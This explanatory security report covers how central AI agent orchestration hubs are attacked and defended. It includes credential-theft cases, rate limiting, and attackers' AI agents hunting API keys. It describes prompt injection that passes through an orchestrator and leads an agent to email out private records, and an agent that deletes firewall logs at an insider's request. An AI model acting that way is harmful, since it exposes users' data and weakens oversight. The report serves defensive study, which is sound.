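# Securing a central AI orchestration hub against API misuse, denial of service and privilege escalation

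## What an AI orchestration hub is and how it can be attacked

An AI orchestration hub is the central system through which an organisation runs its AI agents. It receives tasks, assigns them to agents and models, connects those agents and models to tools, and collects the results. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. For example, it might query a database, read the results and then draft an email. A company with hundreds of agents and dozens of teams needs a hub to control which agent does each task, whose permission it acts with and whose budget it uses.

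An AI orchestration hub goes by several names. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes an "orchestration layer" that plans work, applies policy, tracks progress and checks results. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, also has an orchestration layer, with a "control tower" for observing the whole system. Agents can work without a central controller, as peers or through a shared pool of messages, but *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent systems, describes centralised designs as among the most widely used in practice.

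### The parts

A complete hub has these parts:

- The gateway accepts requests, checks who sent them and forwards them to models or tools.
- The orchestrator is the language model, with its surrounding program, that plans tasks and delegates them to agents.
- The agents carry out the delegated work.
- Tool servers let agents use a database, a program or an outside system. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic proposed in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, as Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*.
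- The credential store holds the keys, passwords and signed permissions that open all of these services.
- Memory keeps the state of unfinished tasks and whatever later tasks may need. Activity logs record what each part did.
- Inference servers run the models and return their output. The organisation may own them or rent them from a model provider.
- The aggregator combines reports, answers or model updates from many sources into one result.

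Few products contain exactly this set. Agent 365, which Microsoft (2025) introduced as a "control plane for AI agents", offers a registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security for agents that may have been built elsewhere. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore can use its agents, memory, tools and gateway together or separately, according to AWS's *AgentCore Agents*. The word "gateway" also has more than one meaning. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Documentation* it means the component that connects agents to tools, while LiteLLM, another widely deployed gateway, usually sits between applications and model providers. A Microsoft (2026) security report covers three AI systems that attackers had broken into: LiteLLM; RAGFlow, which processes and retrieves documents; and Kestra, which runs workflows. All three concentrate credentials and access but have little else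 in common.

Chernov (2026) argues in *Brain API* that the variety arises because each existing control system governs one layer (infrastructure, network, workflow or tool calls), so developers write the remaining control logic into their applications. Chernov bases this on the structure of such systems and does not claim to have measured it, but it fits the products above.

The variety matters for security because components that a diagram shows as separate may not be isolated in the running system. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 sources and divides the work of such systems into ten responsibilities, with access control, orchestration, model access, knowledge and tools each kept separate. It warns that this separation is only logical until the components also have their own credentials, privileges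 and failure modes. A gateway and an orchestrator that run in one process under one account are therefore a single target.

### One request from start to finish

As a hypothetical example, an electricity distributor has a hub that serves 40 teams and coordinates 200 agents. The hub holds keys to 6 model providers and 12 tool servers, and it reads reports from 11 regional sites. The company also has a few inference servers of its own for data that may not leave the building.

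Suppose a planner in the maintenance team asks which transformers need inspection before a forecast storm and asks for draft work orders. The request arrives at the gateway with the team's virtual key, a credential the gateway issued in place of any model provider's real key. The gateway uses the key to identify the team and checks that the team is within its rate limit, the cap on how much a caller may request in a given time. It then passes the request to the orchestrator.

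The hub sends the text to an inference server, which runs the orchestrator's model. If that server belongs to an outside provider, the hub attaches the provider's real key, which the planner never handles. The model returns a plan with three subtasks. One agent will collect condition reports from the 11 sites, another will look up the age and load of each transformer in the asset database, and a third will draft the work orders. Whenever an agent needs a tool, it proposes a call. The hub checks the call against the agent's permissions, takes the right credential from the store and forwards the call to the tool server. The aggregator merges the 11 reports into one ranked list. Memory holds the progress so far, so the job can resume after a crash, and the logs record each call. The orchestrator's model then writes up the result, and the gateway returns it to the planner.

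Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the core of this process as a sequence:

E = i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

Each i is an inference step (the model runs), each φ is a tool call and each r is a response. The symbol ∅ marks the last step, at which the model calls no tool and the loop ends. The formula does not fix n. The model's output determines how long the loop runs, and a delegated subtask can start its own loop. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a single request can fan out into hundreds of tool calls within seconds.

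In the architecture of Yu and colleagues, the orchestrator can decide that an action should happen, but the component that runs the tools must authorise it, and must do so again just before execution because circumstances may have changed since the request. A hub that checks only once may act on permission that is no longer valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" left over from system start-up.

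### Global situational awareness

To do all this, the hub needs "global situational awareness", which here means a current record of every agent, task, permission and report. (AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" for something else, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.) The Digital Transformation Agency says orchestration includes tracking all agents, their progress and their assigned tasks.

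Each agent gets only part of the hub's information. In the standard orchestrator design that Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) examined in *OMNI-LEAK*, the downstream agents have no information about one another's existence. At the distributor, the agent that drafts work orders receives a list of transformers and a template, but has no access to the customer-billing agents, the other teams' tasks or the raw reports from the 11 sites. Having all of this in one place allows the hub to coordinate the agents, but it also allows whoever controls the hub to find out what the company is doing, where it is short of staff and which credential gives access to which system.

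### Three kinds of attack

API misuse means using the hub's programming interface (API), the set of calls through which other software reaches it, for purposes the hub's owner never authorised. The attacker's requests can look valid. For example, a contractor at the distributor could copy the billing team's virtual key from a script and use it to run a private chatbot business. The company would pay for every token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and the logs would attribute the traffic to billing. The Australian Signals Directorate identifies keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect poorly as the ones attackers steal.

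A denial-of-service attack makes the hub unavailable or too slow to use. The usual method is a flood of requests, but the open-ended loop described above allows one that takes much less effort. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes "reasoning-loop denial of service", in which an input keeps an agent reasoning, replanning and calling tools until time, computing power or money runs out. On a storm night at the distributor, one contradictory site report could keep the orchestrator replanning while the outage team's requests wait in the queue. The sender of that report need not be malicious. A small flaw in the orchestration can cause the same loop, and operators will at first have trouble telling an attack from a fault.

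Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those one was granted. For example, a clerk at the distributor who may read work orders but not approve them asks the work-order agent to approve one, and the agent, which has that permission, complies. Security engineers call this pattern, in which a program with high privileges acts for someone with low ones, a "confused deputy". *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a form that is harder to catch. An agent that may both read confidential documents and send external email can be used to steal those documents by doing one after the other, and a check that looks at one call at a time will pass both.

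One incident can involve all three attacks. The contractor with the stolen billing key may use up the team's quota, locking out its legitimate users, and the key may also give them access to tools that no contractor should have.

### Who attacks, and from where

An outsider starts with no credential. The obvious targets are the gateway's public address and any management page left open to the internet. An outsider can also plant text in material the agents read, such as a supplier's invoice or a public web page. If the model follows that text as an instruction, the attack is called prompt injection. An outsider can therefore get text to the distributor's orchestrator without any access to its network.

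Legitimate users with a valid key can use everything the hub will do on their behalf. Where the separation between tenants (the teams or customers that share a hub) is weak, they can also reach other tenants' data. Search systems rank documents by relevance to the question, without checking who may read them. When Arceo and Narsing left out an authorisation check, 98 to 100% of their probes returned another tenant's data. Misusing this access may not take much skill. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

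An attacker who compromises an agent or tool server is already inside the system. A captured agent has its own tools and whatever data they return, and a captured tool server can feed false or hostile text to every agent that calls it. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that giving each agent only a partial picture limits what a captured agent can do alone, but their experiment shows that an attack can spread through the orchestrator. Text planted in a public database table took over the agent that queried it. That agent's reply misled the orchestrator, which then told a third agent to email private records out. Four of the five models they tested fell to at least one version of the attack. Those models date from 2025, so the success rates may not carry over to current ones, but the attack route does, because it relies on the orchestrator's ordinary job of passing results along. An attacker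 who captures the orchestrator itself can skip these steps, which is why *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) labels it a "Single Point of Trust".

The machine operator, who runs the computers under the hub, may be a system administrator, a cloud company's employee, or an intruder with either one's access. On an ordinary server, the operator can replace the hub's software, edit its logs and read its memory, including credentials in use. Security designs for agents often leave out this threat. Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude an insider with access to the infrastructure, and Muruaga assumes that nobody can compromise the components that enforce policy and manage keys. These simplifications are reasonable for each work's purpose, but the resulting guarantees hold only if the operator does not abuse this access.

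Nobody can yet say with much confidence which of these attackers does the most harm to hubs. Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that had attacked real agent systems and published their materials, and found that most of the evidence concerned single agents.

### Four views on where protection should rest

Some defenders focus on securing the gateway with strict identity checks, virtual keys, rate limits and closed management pages. Microsoft takes this approach, advising customers to treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", systems whose compromise endangers everything else.

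People who favor limiting the hub's authority assume that attackers will compromise some part of it anyway, and want to keep the damage small. Muruaga argues that an injected instruction is dangerous only to the extent that the agent has authority to act on it, and that software outside the model should therefore narrow that authority at every step from user to orchestrator to agent to tool.

The hub can guard against a dishonest or hacked machine operator by running in a trusted execution environment and proving what software it runs. The environment is a part of the processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated, so the operator cannot access it. Remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, lets a distant party check the program before handing over any keys.

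Splitting the hub into several smaller hubs, or replacing it with agents that coordinate as peers, removes the single high-value target. However, according to Baek and colleagues, the security of peer designs depends on the peers' identities, the integrity of their messages and their resistance to malicious coalitions.

An organisation can combine all four, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends overlapping layers rather than relying on any one mechanism. But the four compete for the same engineers' time and reduce speed and convenience. In one set of simulated attacks, Muruaga's checks cut the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100% to zero, and added well under a millisecond of delay. They also reduced the agents' utility, roughly the share of legitimate work completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Arceo and Narsing concede that running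 the whole loop on the server slows down tools that could have run on the user's own machine, and gives teams less freedom to build agents their own way. If an engineer at the distributor spends the autumn splitting one hub into three, they can't use that time to tighten permissions on the 12 tool servers, and they will have three gateways to patch afterwards.

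## Why attackers go for the hub

An attacker can gain the credentials a hub stores, its view of the whole organisation, its authority to act, and leverage over everyone who depends on it staying up, whereas a single agent offers only a little of each.

Suppose an attacker takes over the distributor's agent that looks up the age and load of transformers. The attacker can query the asset database within the agent's permissions and send the orchestrator false answers. The agent holds no model provider's key and has no access to the other 199 agents' work. If it stops working, the maintenance team loses a lookup tool.

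An attacker who takes over the hub gets the keys to 6 model providers and 12 tool servers, along with the virtual keys of 40 teams. They can also read the regional sites' reports, which show the weakest equipment. They can make any tool call that any agent is allowed to make, and the logs will attribute it to that agent. They could also shut the hub down during a storm, or demand money not to.

### The argument from concentration

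It is tempting to go straight from this list to the conclusion that attackers prefer hubs, but that step needs a premise about effort. Let v be what one agent is worth to an attacker and c the cost of breaking into it, and let V and C be the same quantities for the hub. The hub is the better target when

V / C > v / c

or in words, when it is worth more per unit of effort. Counting only credentials for outside services, and pretending that all of them are equally valuable, the distributor's hub is worth 18 times as much as an agent that reaches one tool server. It would have to be more than 18 times as hard to break into before the attacker did better with the agent. Many hubs are nowhere near that hard: when Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or no key at all.

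However, a lot of online crime involves no such comparison. A program that tries to break into every reachable machine costs almost nothing per machine, and the attacker learns what a machine is worth only after getting in. On this explanation, attackers break into hubs simply because hubs are exposed, like any other badly configured server.

We would expect attackers who were looking for a hub to take what only a hub has once they get in, and those who found one by chance to do what they do on any server, which is usually to mine cryptocurrency with the victim's processors. There is plenty of evidence of both behaviours.

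### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

The most detailed cases are the three that Microsoft described in August 2026.

In the LiteLLM case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway's exposed surface, probably by combining a flaw that let logged-in users run commands with another that weakened the login check. Their program read the running gateway's credentials: model providers' keys, the master key that administers the gateway, and the connection details for its database. The attackers used the connection details to log in to the database and copy the tables that list models and virtual keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, deleted other criminals' miners and left themselves a way to log in again. Because a gateway serves many applications, the theft exposed the accounts of everyone who used it, whereas the same theft from an ordinary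 web server would expose one application's credentials.

The RAGFlow intruder was more patient. Microsoft first saw a probe that made the server fetch an outside address, and several days later the intruder was running code on the server. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw made this possible. The intruder changed the program's start-up files so that whenever a user added or edited the settings for a model provider, a hidden routine copied the key, the provider's name and the model's name to an outside server. RAGFlow keeps these settings for every tenant, so one change to shared code could collect keys from all of them. Replacing a stolen key might not have helped, because a tenant who entered the new key through the same settings page would have exposed it too. Microsoft found no miner and no interactive remote session, so the intruder seems to have wanted only credentials.

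In the Kestra case, the attackers probably got in through a flaw that let them skip the login. They then defined a workflow containing their own commands, which needed no further exploit because Kestra is built to execute tasks. From inside, they reached the control interface for the machine's containers (the isolated packages in which programs run side by side) and read the settings of neighbouring containers, where operators often keep cloud keys and database passwords. They installed a cryptocurrency miner, and later gathered more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage. The attackers did most of the damage by using Kestra's own authority, since whoever controls a workflow engine can already run programs and may be able to reach whatever runs next to it.

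In the cases Microsoft describes, the attackers knew where each product stores its keys. Microsoft does not name the victims or say how many systems it examined, so the cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

### What attackers did on decoys

Decoys, or honeypots, give a broader view. They are machines that look vulnerable but have no real users, so almost everything that reaches them is a scan or an attack.

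Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, several tools for building agents, a database for AI applications and a program for running models. On the LiteLLM decoys, intruders searched the running program's memory for the master key because it was not in any file on disk. A general-purpose password stealer would have missed it. Some intruders also asked the models behind the gateway to identify themselves. From the answer, they could work out whose account they had reached and decide whether to steal the key, run their own work on the victim's quota or move on.

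Attackers on the Wiz decoys also tried to use the agents' authority. They sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that contacted the attacker's server, which would prove that the agent obeyed outsiders. Wiz reconstructed these prompts from the commands that followed and did not capture their wording. The successful sessions ended with the attacker deploying a cryptocurrency miner. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy of the agent-building tool Flowise and observed one intruder steal the decoy's credentials and then try to misuse its agent.

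Wiz published no totals, so its study cannot say whether one intruder in three went for the master key or one in three hundred.

Amazon's evidence is unusual because it includes the attackers' own notes. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises the account that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, published on 13 November. From 3 October to 5 November, some of Amazon's decoys posed as inference servers, and attackers connected their own AI agents to them to get free model output. An agent sends its model the context for planning the next step, so Amazon received the agents' instructions, their tool-call history and the findings they had logged on what Amazon calls "hundreds of targets".

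In one campaign in those notes, the agents hunted for model providers' keys. They looked for exposed gateways, including LiteLLM and One API, and for application builders such as Dify, then took the keys stored inside, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. They graded a lead as level 1, a key that made a working call as level 2, and a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value. According to Amazon, the attackers ran their own model gateway on the stolen keys and used it to search for more. Most of the methods were ordinary, such as claiming unfinished installations, opening management pages that had no login and trying default passwords.

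These working notes concern real targets rather than decoys, which partly answers the usual complaint about decoy evidence. But AI agents wrote the notes and may have overstated what they took, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* cautions that little is known about the effect on victims.

In December Amazon described a different decoy, which posed as a tool server. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon had stocked it with fake tools that seemed able to fetch cloud credentials and run commands. An attacker's agent requested the tool list and picked out the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tried the fake credentials. The test shows that an intruder's agent can use a well-labelled tool server as easily as the owner's agent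 can. It doesn't show what the intruder's agent would have preferred on a real hub, because Amazon chose the bait.

### The LiteLLM package thefts

An attacker can also reach many hubs at once by tampering with software that they install. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026.

The March attack on LiteLLM began with a different product, the security scanner Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Aqua, which makes Trivy, disclosed a break-in on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but this took several days and Aqua did not revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones as they were issued. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP took over Trivy's releases. It did the same to tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23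 March. On 24 March it uploaded two versions of LiteLLM containing a credential-stealing program to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages.

Aqua's statement is fairly strong evidence that the first break-in led to the Trivy attack. The evidence that the Trivy attack led to the LiteLLM one is weaker. The same group carried out both within five days, using the same method, but Help Net Security traces the LiteLLM release only to a maintainer's hijacked account and does not establish where the attackers got the login.

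Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package badly disrupted his own computer. The harm is hard to measure. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build systems. Nobody has shown how many of those credentials the thieves went on to use. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

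The second attack, in October, is better documented because LiteLLM published its own investigation, including findings that embarrass the company. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally committed a master key to a public code repository. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the key opened an internal tool for running AI agents, which makes the tool a small hub. The company noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key, and in October an attacker used it to enter the tool. The company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the attack from that key to three stolen credentials for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then to the malicious release of 21 October.

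That release stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000. That figure overstates the number of victims, since one company's build system may fetch the same package many times a day. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to find out which AI models each account could use. Martin reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of late October.

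The October incident supports the argument from concentration most directly. One key to a system that ran agents led to credentials for all of the company's code, and through the code to its users. The March attack is weaker support because TeamPCP also hijacked a security scanner and code editor add-ons, which suggests that it wanted software with many users, whether or not that software was a gateway.

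### How quickly attackers move

Defenders would most like to know how long they have between the publication of a flaw and its first use against a hub, but good measurements are hard to find for AI gateways. Wiz observes, without giving figures, that attackers often start before a flaw has a CVE number, the catalogue entry by which most companies learn of it. LiteLLM and its rivals are open-source, so an attacker can see a repair in the public code as soon as a developer makes it and work back to the flaw. A company that waits for the catalogue entry may therefore be attacked before it learns of the flaw. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Amazon and the security company Miggo believe the window has shrunk to hours, but this comes from a conference interview and is not a measurement.

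Amazon measures the time between a new decoy machine going online and the first attack on an AI flaw. The median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the shortest time was 87 seconds, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. Because the flaw may be an old one, these figures are of little use for deciding how fast to install repairs, but they do show the risk to new installations. If an engineer at the distributor puts a test gateway online and plans to set the password a couple of hours later, an attack may well come first.

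Attackers need little time. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions using ARTEX, the AI attack tool behind the key hunt that Amazon recorded, went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Using a stolen credential takes even less time. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake Amazon credentials on decoy machines in late August and early September 2026. One operator stole 53 of them over six days and tried each on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of stealing it. A security team that reviews its alerts only once a day will discover such a theft after the attacker has already run up charges.

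### Did they want a hub, or just a computer?

Cryptocurrency miners appeared in two of Microsoft's three cases and repeatedly on the Wiz decoys. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes the plainest example. In July 2026 the security company Darktrace examined a LiteLLM gateway that had privileged access to Amazon's hosted models, and found that intruders had used the gateway to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on almost any computer.

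Decoy servers attract scanners in particular. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 fake LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers online and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by asking for a list of models or a version number. Only about 680 of the addresses (6%) asked a model to generate anything. Amazon counted about 689,000 attempts on AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, which 林 gives as an 800% increase. This does not necessarily mean that there are nine times as many attackers, because a few busy scanners can produce a great many attempts.

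Most of these numbers also come from companies that sell protection, including Microsoft, Wiz, Amazon and Darktrace. These companies have little reason to publish an uneventful month of decoy traffic, so their reports are a poor guide to how common the attacks are. There is less reason to doubt the individual observations, which come from different systems and agree on what the thieves took. LiteLLM's account of October is consistent with them, even though the company had a strong motive to downplay what happened.

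Both accounts are partly right, but for different stages of an attack. Intruders seem to find hubs largely indiscriminately, but many then choose their actions to suit the product. A thief needs to know a product well to pull LiteLLM's master key out of memory or to alter the page where RAGFlow's tenants enter their keys. The attackers in Amazon's case searched for gateways by name. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) recall in *Agentic Attacks* that Wiz had linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms, all disclosed in October, to a trend of attacks run by AI agents, which also looks like more than chance. Intruders can also combine mining with theft, as the LiteLLM intruders in Microsoft's case did.

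The evidence supports a narrower claim than the argument from concentration, namely that attackers want credentials for AI models and cloud accounts and take them wherever they find them. The operator who stole keys from hrbrmstr's decoys found them in ordinary files and didn't need a gateway. A hub attracts such attackers because it has many keys in one place. If the distributor's hub held no keys, they would probably lose interest in it, however much data it held on transformers.

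There is less evidence that the hub's other attractions draw attackers. The Kestra case shows that attackers have used a hub's authority to act, though mostly to run miners and find more credentials. Extortion that exploits dependence on a hub is plausible, because Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using the same two flaws as Microsoft's LiteLLM case. But the attackers in Microsoft's three cases did not try to shut the system down, and a miner does better if nobody notices it. The FBI gives an example from outside AI of dependence on a shared service. Attackers who compromised a cloud backup service gained access to more than 2,250 of its downstream tenants. That kind of concentration is also the main argument for splitting up a hub.

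### Theft of the overall picture

None of these incidents shows an attacker stealing the hub's combined view of an organisation. The closest example in the Microsoft cases is the LiteLLM database, whose tables of models and virtual keys describe part of how a company uses AI. Amazon's December intruder listed storage areas and user accounts. In both cases the attackers seem to have wanted this information to find more credentials or data to steal.

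Researchers at Zenity Labs have shown that such a theft is possible. They started with one publicly reachable agent on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and used an over-broad default permission to reach every other agent in the same account and region. They could read private conversations and alter the agents' memory, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The demonstration gave them much of what a spy would want from a hub.

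The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A decoy has no real company behind it, so it holds no picture of a company to steal, and decoy studies could not detect this motive even if it were common. Miners can be noticed by their processor use and thieves of model keys by the bills they run up, but someone who copies a hub's reports leaves neither sign. Spies are the most likely to want these reports, and at least one such group is using the same tools. Wiz had earlier disclosed that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had tried to use ARTEX to reach other software companies through their suppliers.

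The danger to the distributor's 18 service keys is therefore well documented. The evidence that its knowledge of which substations would fail first is also in danger comes from demonstrations and from reasoning about what a hub contains. The theft of that knowledge could still be worse, because the company can replace a stolen key in an afternoon but cannot replace its substations.

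## Guarding the entrance with identity checks, quotas and rate limits

Most of the recorded break-ins began with something exposed to the internet, such as a login that attackers could skip or a management page without a password. Supporters of guarding the entrance see this as evidence for their approach. If every request to the distributor's 200 agents passes through one gateway, the company has to get one login check right instead of 200. The gateway can also meter each team's usage, log who requested what, and cut off one caller without disturbing the rest. Without a gateway, a company trying to stop a runaway script first has to find out which of its six model providers the script is calling, and with whose key.

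But a mistake at the gateway affects everybody, so supporters of this view want to protect it like the organisation's most sensitive systems. Microsoft labels gateways "Tier-0", a term normally used for the servers that control every employee's login.

In a May report on badly configured AI applications, Microsoft (2026) argues that many of the most dangerous risks come from settings that leave a powerful function open to the internet with too little protection, rather than from new attack techniques. The management interface, where administrators add models and issue keys, is an obvious one to close because the distributor's planners never need it. In its guidance for AI on its Azure cloud, Microsoft recommends putting such interfaces behind an entry point to a private network, requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in, and granting administrator rights only when someone needs them.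 It separately recommends switching off static keys for Azure's AI services entirely, so that callers must sign in through the company's identity system. Thieves then have no key to steal, but Microsoft acknowledges that one of its own development tools stops working without key access.

### Gateways that anyone could enter

In a Wiz scan of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways, Shriki found 294 (9.6%) open to strangers. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 191 of the open gateways had no key set and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide. LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on login checks. Until a change in version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key treated every caller as an administrator.

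Wiz ran this scan in February 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Shodan cannot detect gateways on private networks, where more careful operators probably keep theirs, so the share among all gateways is likely lower. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so nobody has a current figure. Some of the February instances may also have been decoys or test systems.

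LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key. The setup guide tells administrators to replace the example key, and it is fair to expect them to read it. But nearly a tenth of the visible installations have the same mistake, so it would be safer if the program wouldn't start until someone set a new random key.

Shriki describes another flaw that a good master key would not have stopped. LiteLLM had a separate login check for callers who wanted to use tool servers. It accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and credentials from outside services such as GitHub, which it was supposed to forward to the outside service for verification. When a credential failed LiteLLM's own check, the program treated it as an outside credential and opened a session under a blank identity. It did not check whether the credential really came from an outside service,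 so a caller could get in with a made-up one.

What such a caller could do depended on which tool servers the operator had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation suggested that setting for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. At the distributor, such a knowledge base might well describe its substations. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and later recorded attackers exploiting it on Wiz's decoys. LiteLLM has released a fix. The general remedy is to refuse any caller whose credential fails a check and to use the same login check at every entry point to the gateway.

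Shriki and LiteLLM disagree about the severity of a third flaw, which let an administrator run code on the gateway. Wiz says it gave complete control of the container, while LiteLLM rates it 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already be an administrator. Both assessments are reasonable, because only a few trusted people could have used the flaw on a gateway with a strong master key, but anyone could have used it on the 294 open gateways.

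Changing a default key takes minutes, whereas fixing the login flaw required a software upgrade. Upgrading immediately can be dangerous, because anyone who installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases as soon as it appeared got the attacker's code. Operators can reduce this risk by installing security fixes at once and waiting a few days before installing other releases, though an attacker who controls the releases can label a malicious one as a security fix.

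### What thieves do with a stolen key

"LLMjacking" is security companies' term for using someone else's AI account at the owner's expense. According to Sysdig, it went from a nuisance to a trade in early 2026, when researchers documented a campaign that searched for exposed AI services, tested the quality of the access and resold it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports discounts of 70 to 90% on standard subscription prices. Resellers can afford this because the victim pays for the tokens.

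Many of these resellers run "transfer stations", services that forward paying customers' requests to model providers through stolen or fraudulent accounts. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a transfer station can generate tens of millions of API calls a day. In cases it has handled, thieves connected a stolen credential to one within minutes, and the owner's charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft. Okta lists a loss of similar size, possibly from the same case, along with $600,000 in credits taken from an AI testing organisation and a $25,000 bill sent to a software architect. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a small startup whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days.

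All four companies sell security products or services and naturally pick memorable bills, so the typical loss is probably much smaller. But the worst cases matter when deciding on a cap, because a cap is meant for those cases and is easy to set.

### Virtual keys, spending caps and alerts

When the gateway issues a virtual key, it stores a record of the key's owner, the models the key may call, its rate limit, its expiry date and the most it may spend. It checks each request against this record before attaching the provider's real key. If someone steals the distributor's billing key, an administrator can cancel it without changing anything for the other 39 teams. The thief also can't use it anywhere except at the gateway, which can refuse connections from outside the company's network. (A thief who gets the real provider key avoids all of this, so the hub has to protect those keys separately.)

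The spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. In IBM's example, a working cap set at twice the startup's usual bill would have stopped the thief at $360. IBM mentions that thieves have exceeded usage caps in some cases. This can happen, for example, when the gateway adds up the cost only after the model has finished answering.

Alerts can catch misuse before a key reaches its cap. A gateway can flag a key when its spending reaches ten times the daily average, or when someone uses it to call a model its owner has never used or to connect from a new country. Thieves can test a key within seconds, so some systems act before anyone reads the alert. Okta reports that certain AI providers automatically log out the affected users and remove their payment cards.

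Automatic suspension is risky for the distributor because the outage team's usage on a storm night looks just like key theft. It rises tenfold within an hour, and half the staff connect from home. The company might let the gateway suspend the billing team's key automatically but have it phone an engineer about the outage team's key.

Decoy keys raise fewer false alarms. hrbrmstr planted Amazon credentials that had no permissions and served only to raise an alarm when someone tried them. The setup needed one policy document. The distributor could leave a similar virtual key in an old script, where no legitimate program would use it. The key would detect only thieves who happened to pick it up, but almost every alarm would be real.

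### How a rate limit works

Rate limits control how quickly requests can be made, whereas spending caps limit the total spent. The most common rate-limiting method is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to make a request, not tokens of text, so calling them permits is clearer.

Each caller has a bucket that holds at most B permits. The gateway adds r permits per second until the bucket is full, and discards any further ones. Each request uses up one permit, and the gateway refuses a request that finds the bucket empty. A caller starts with no more than B permits and receives no more than rt during the next t seconds, so the number of requests in that time is at most

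B + rt

With B = 60, r = 1 per second and t = 60 seconds, the caller can make 60 + 1 × 60 = 120 requests in the first minute. After that the bucket is empty, and the caller can make only one request per second. B sets how large a burst the gateway tolerates, which matters when a planner opens a page that sends 20 requests at once, and r sets the long-run average rate.

A simpler method, the fixed window, counts requests per clock minute and resets the count when the next minute begins. If the limit is 60 per minute, a caller can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The gateway receives 120 requests within two seconds, though the caller has obeyed the limit. The bucket above would allow at most 62 in that time.

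Over a full minute, however, both methods can let through 120 requests, so setting r = 1 does not limit traffic to 60 requests a minute. To guarantee no more than 60 requests in any 60 seconds, the administrator has to choose settings for which B + 60r = 60, such as B = 30 and r = 0.5, which halves the long-run average. Alternatively, the gateway can use a sliding window, storing the time of every recent request and counting those from the past 60 seconds. This is exact but takes more memory.

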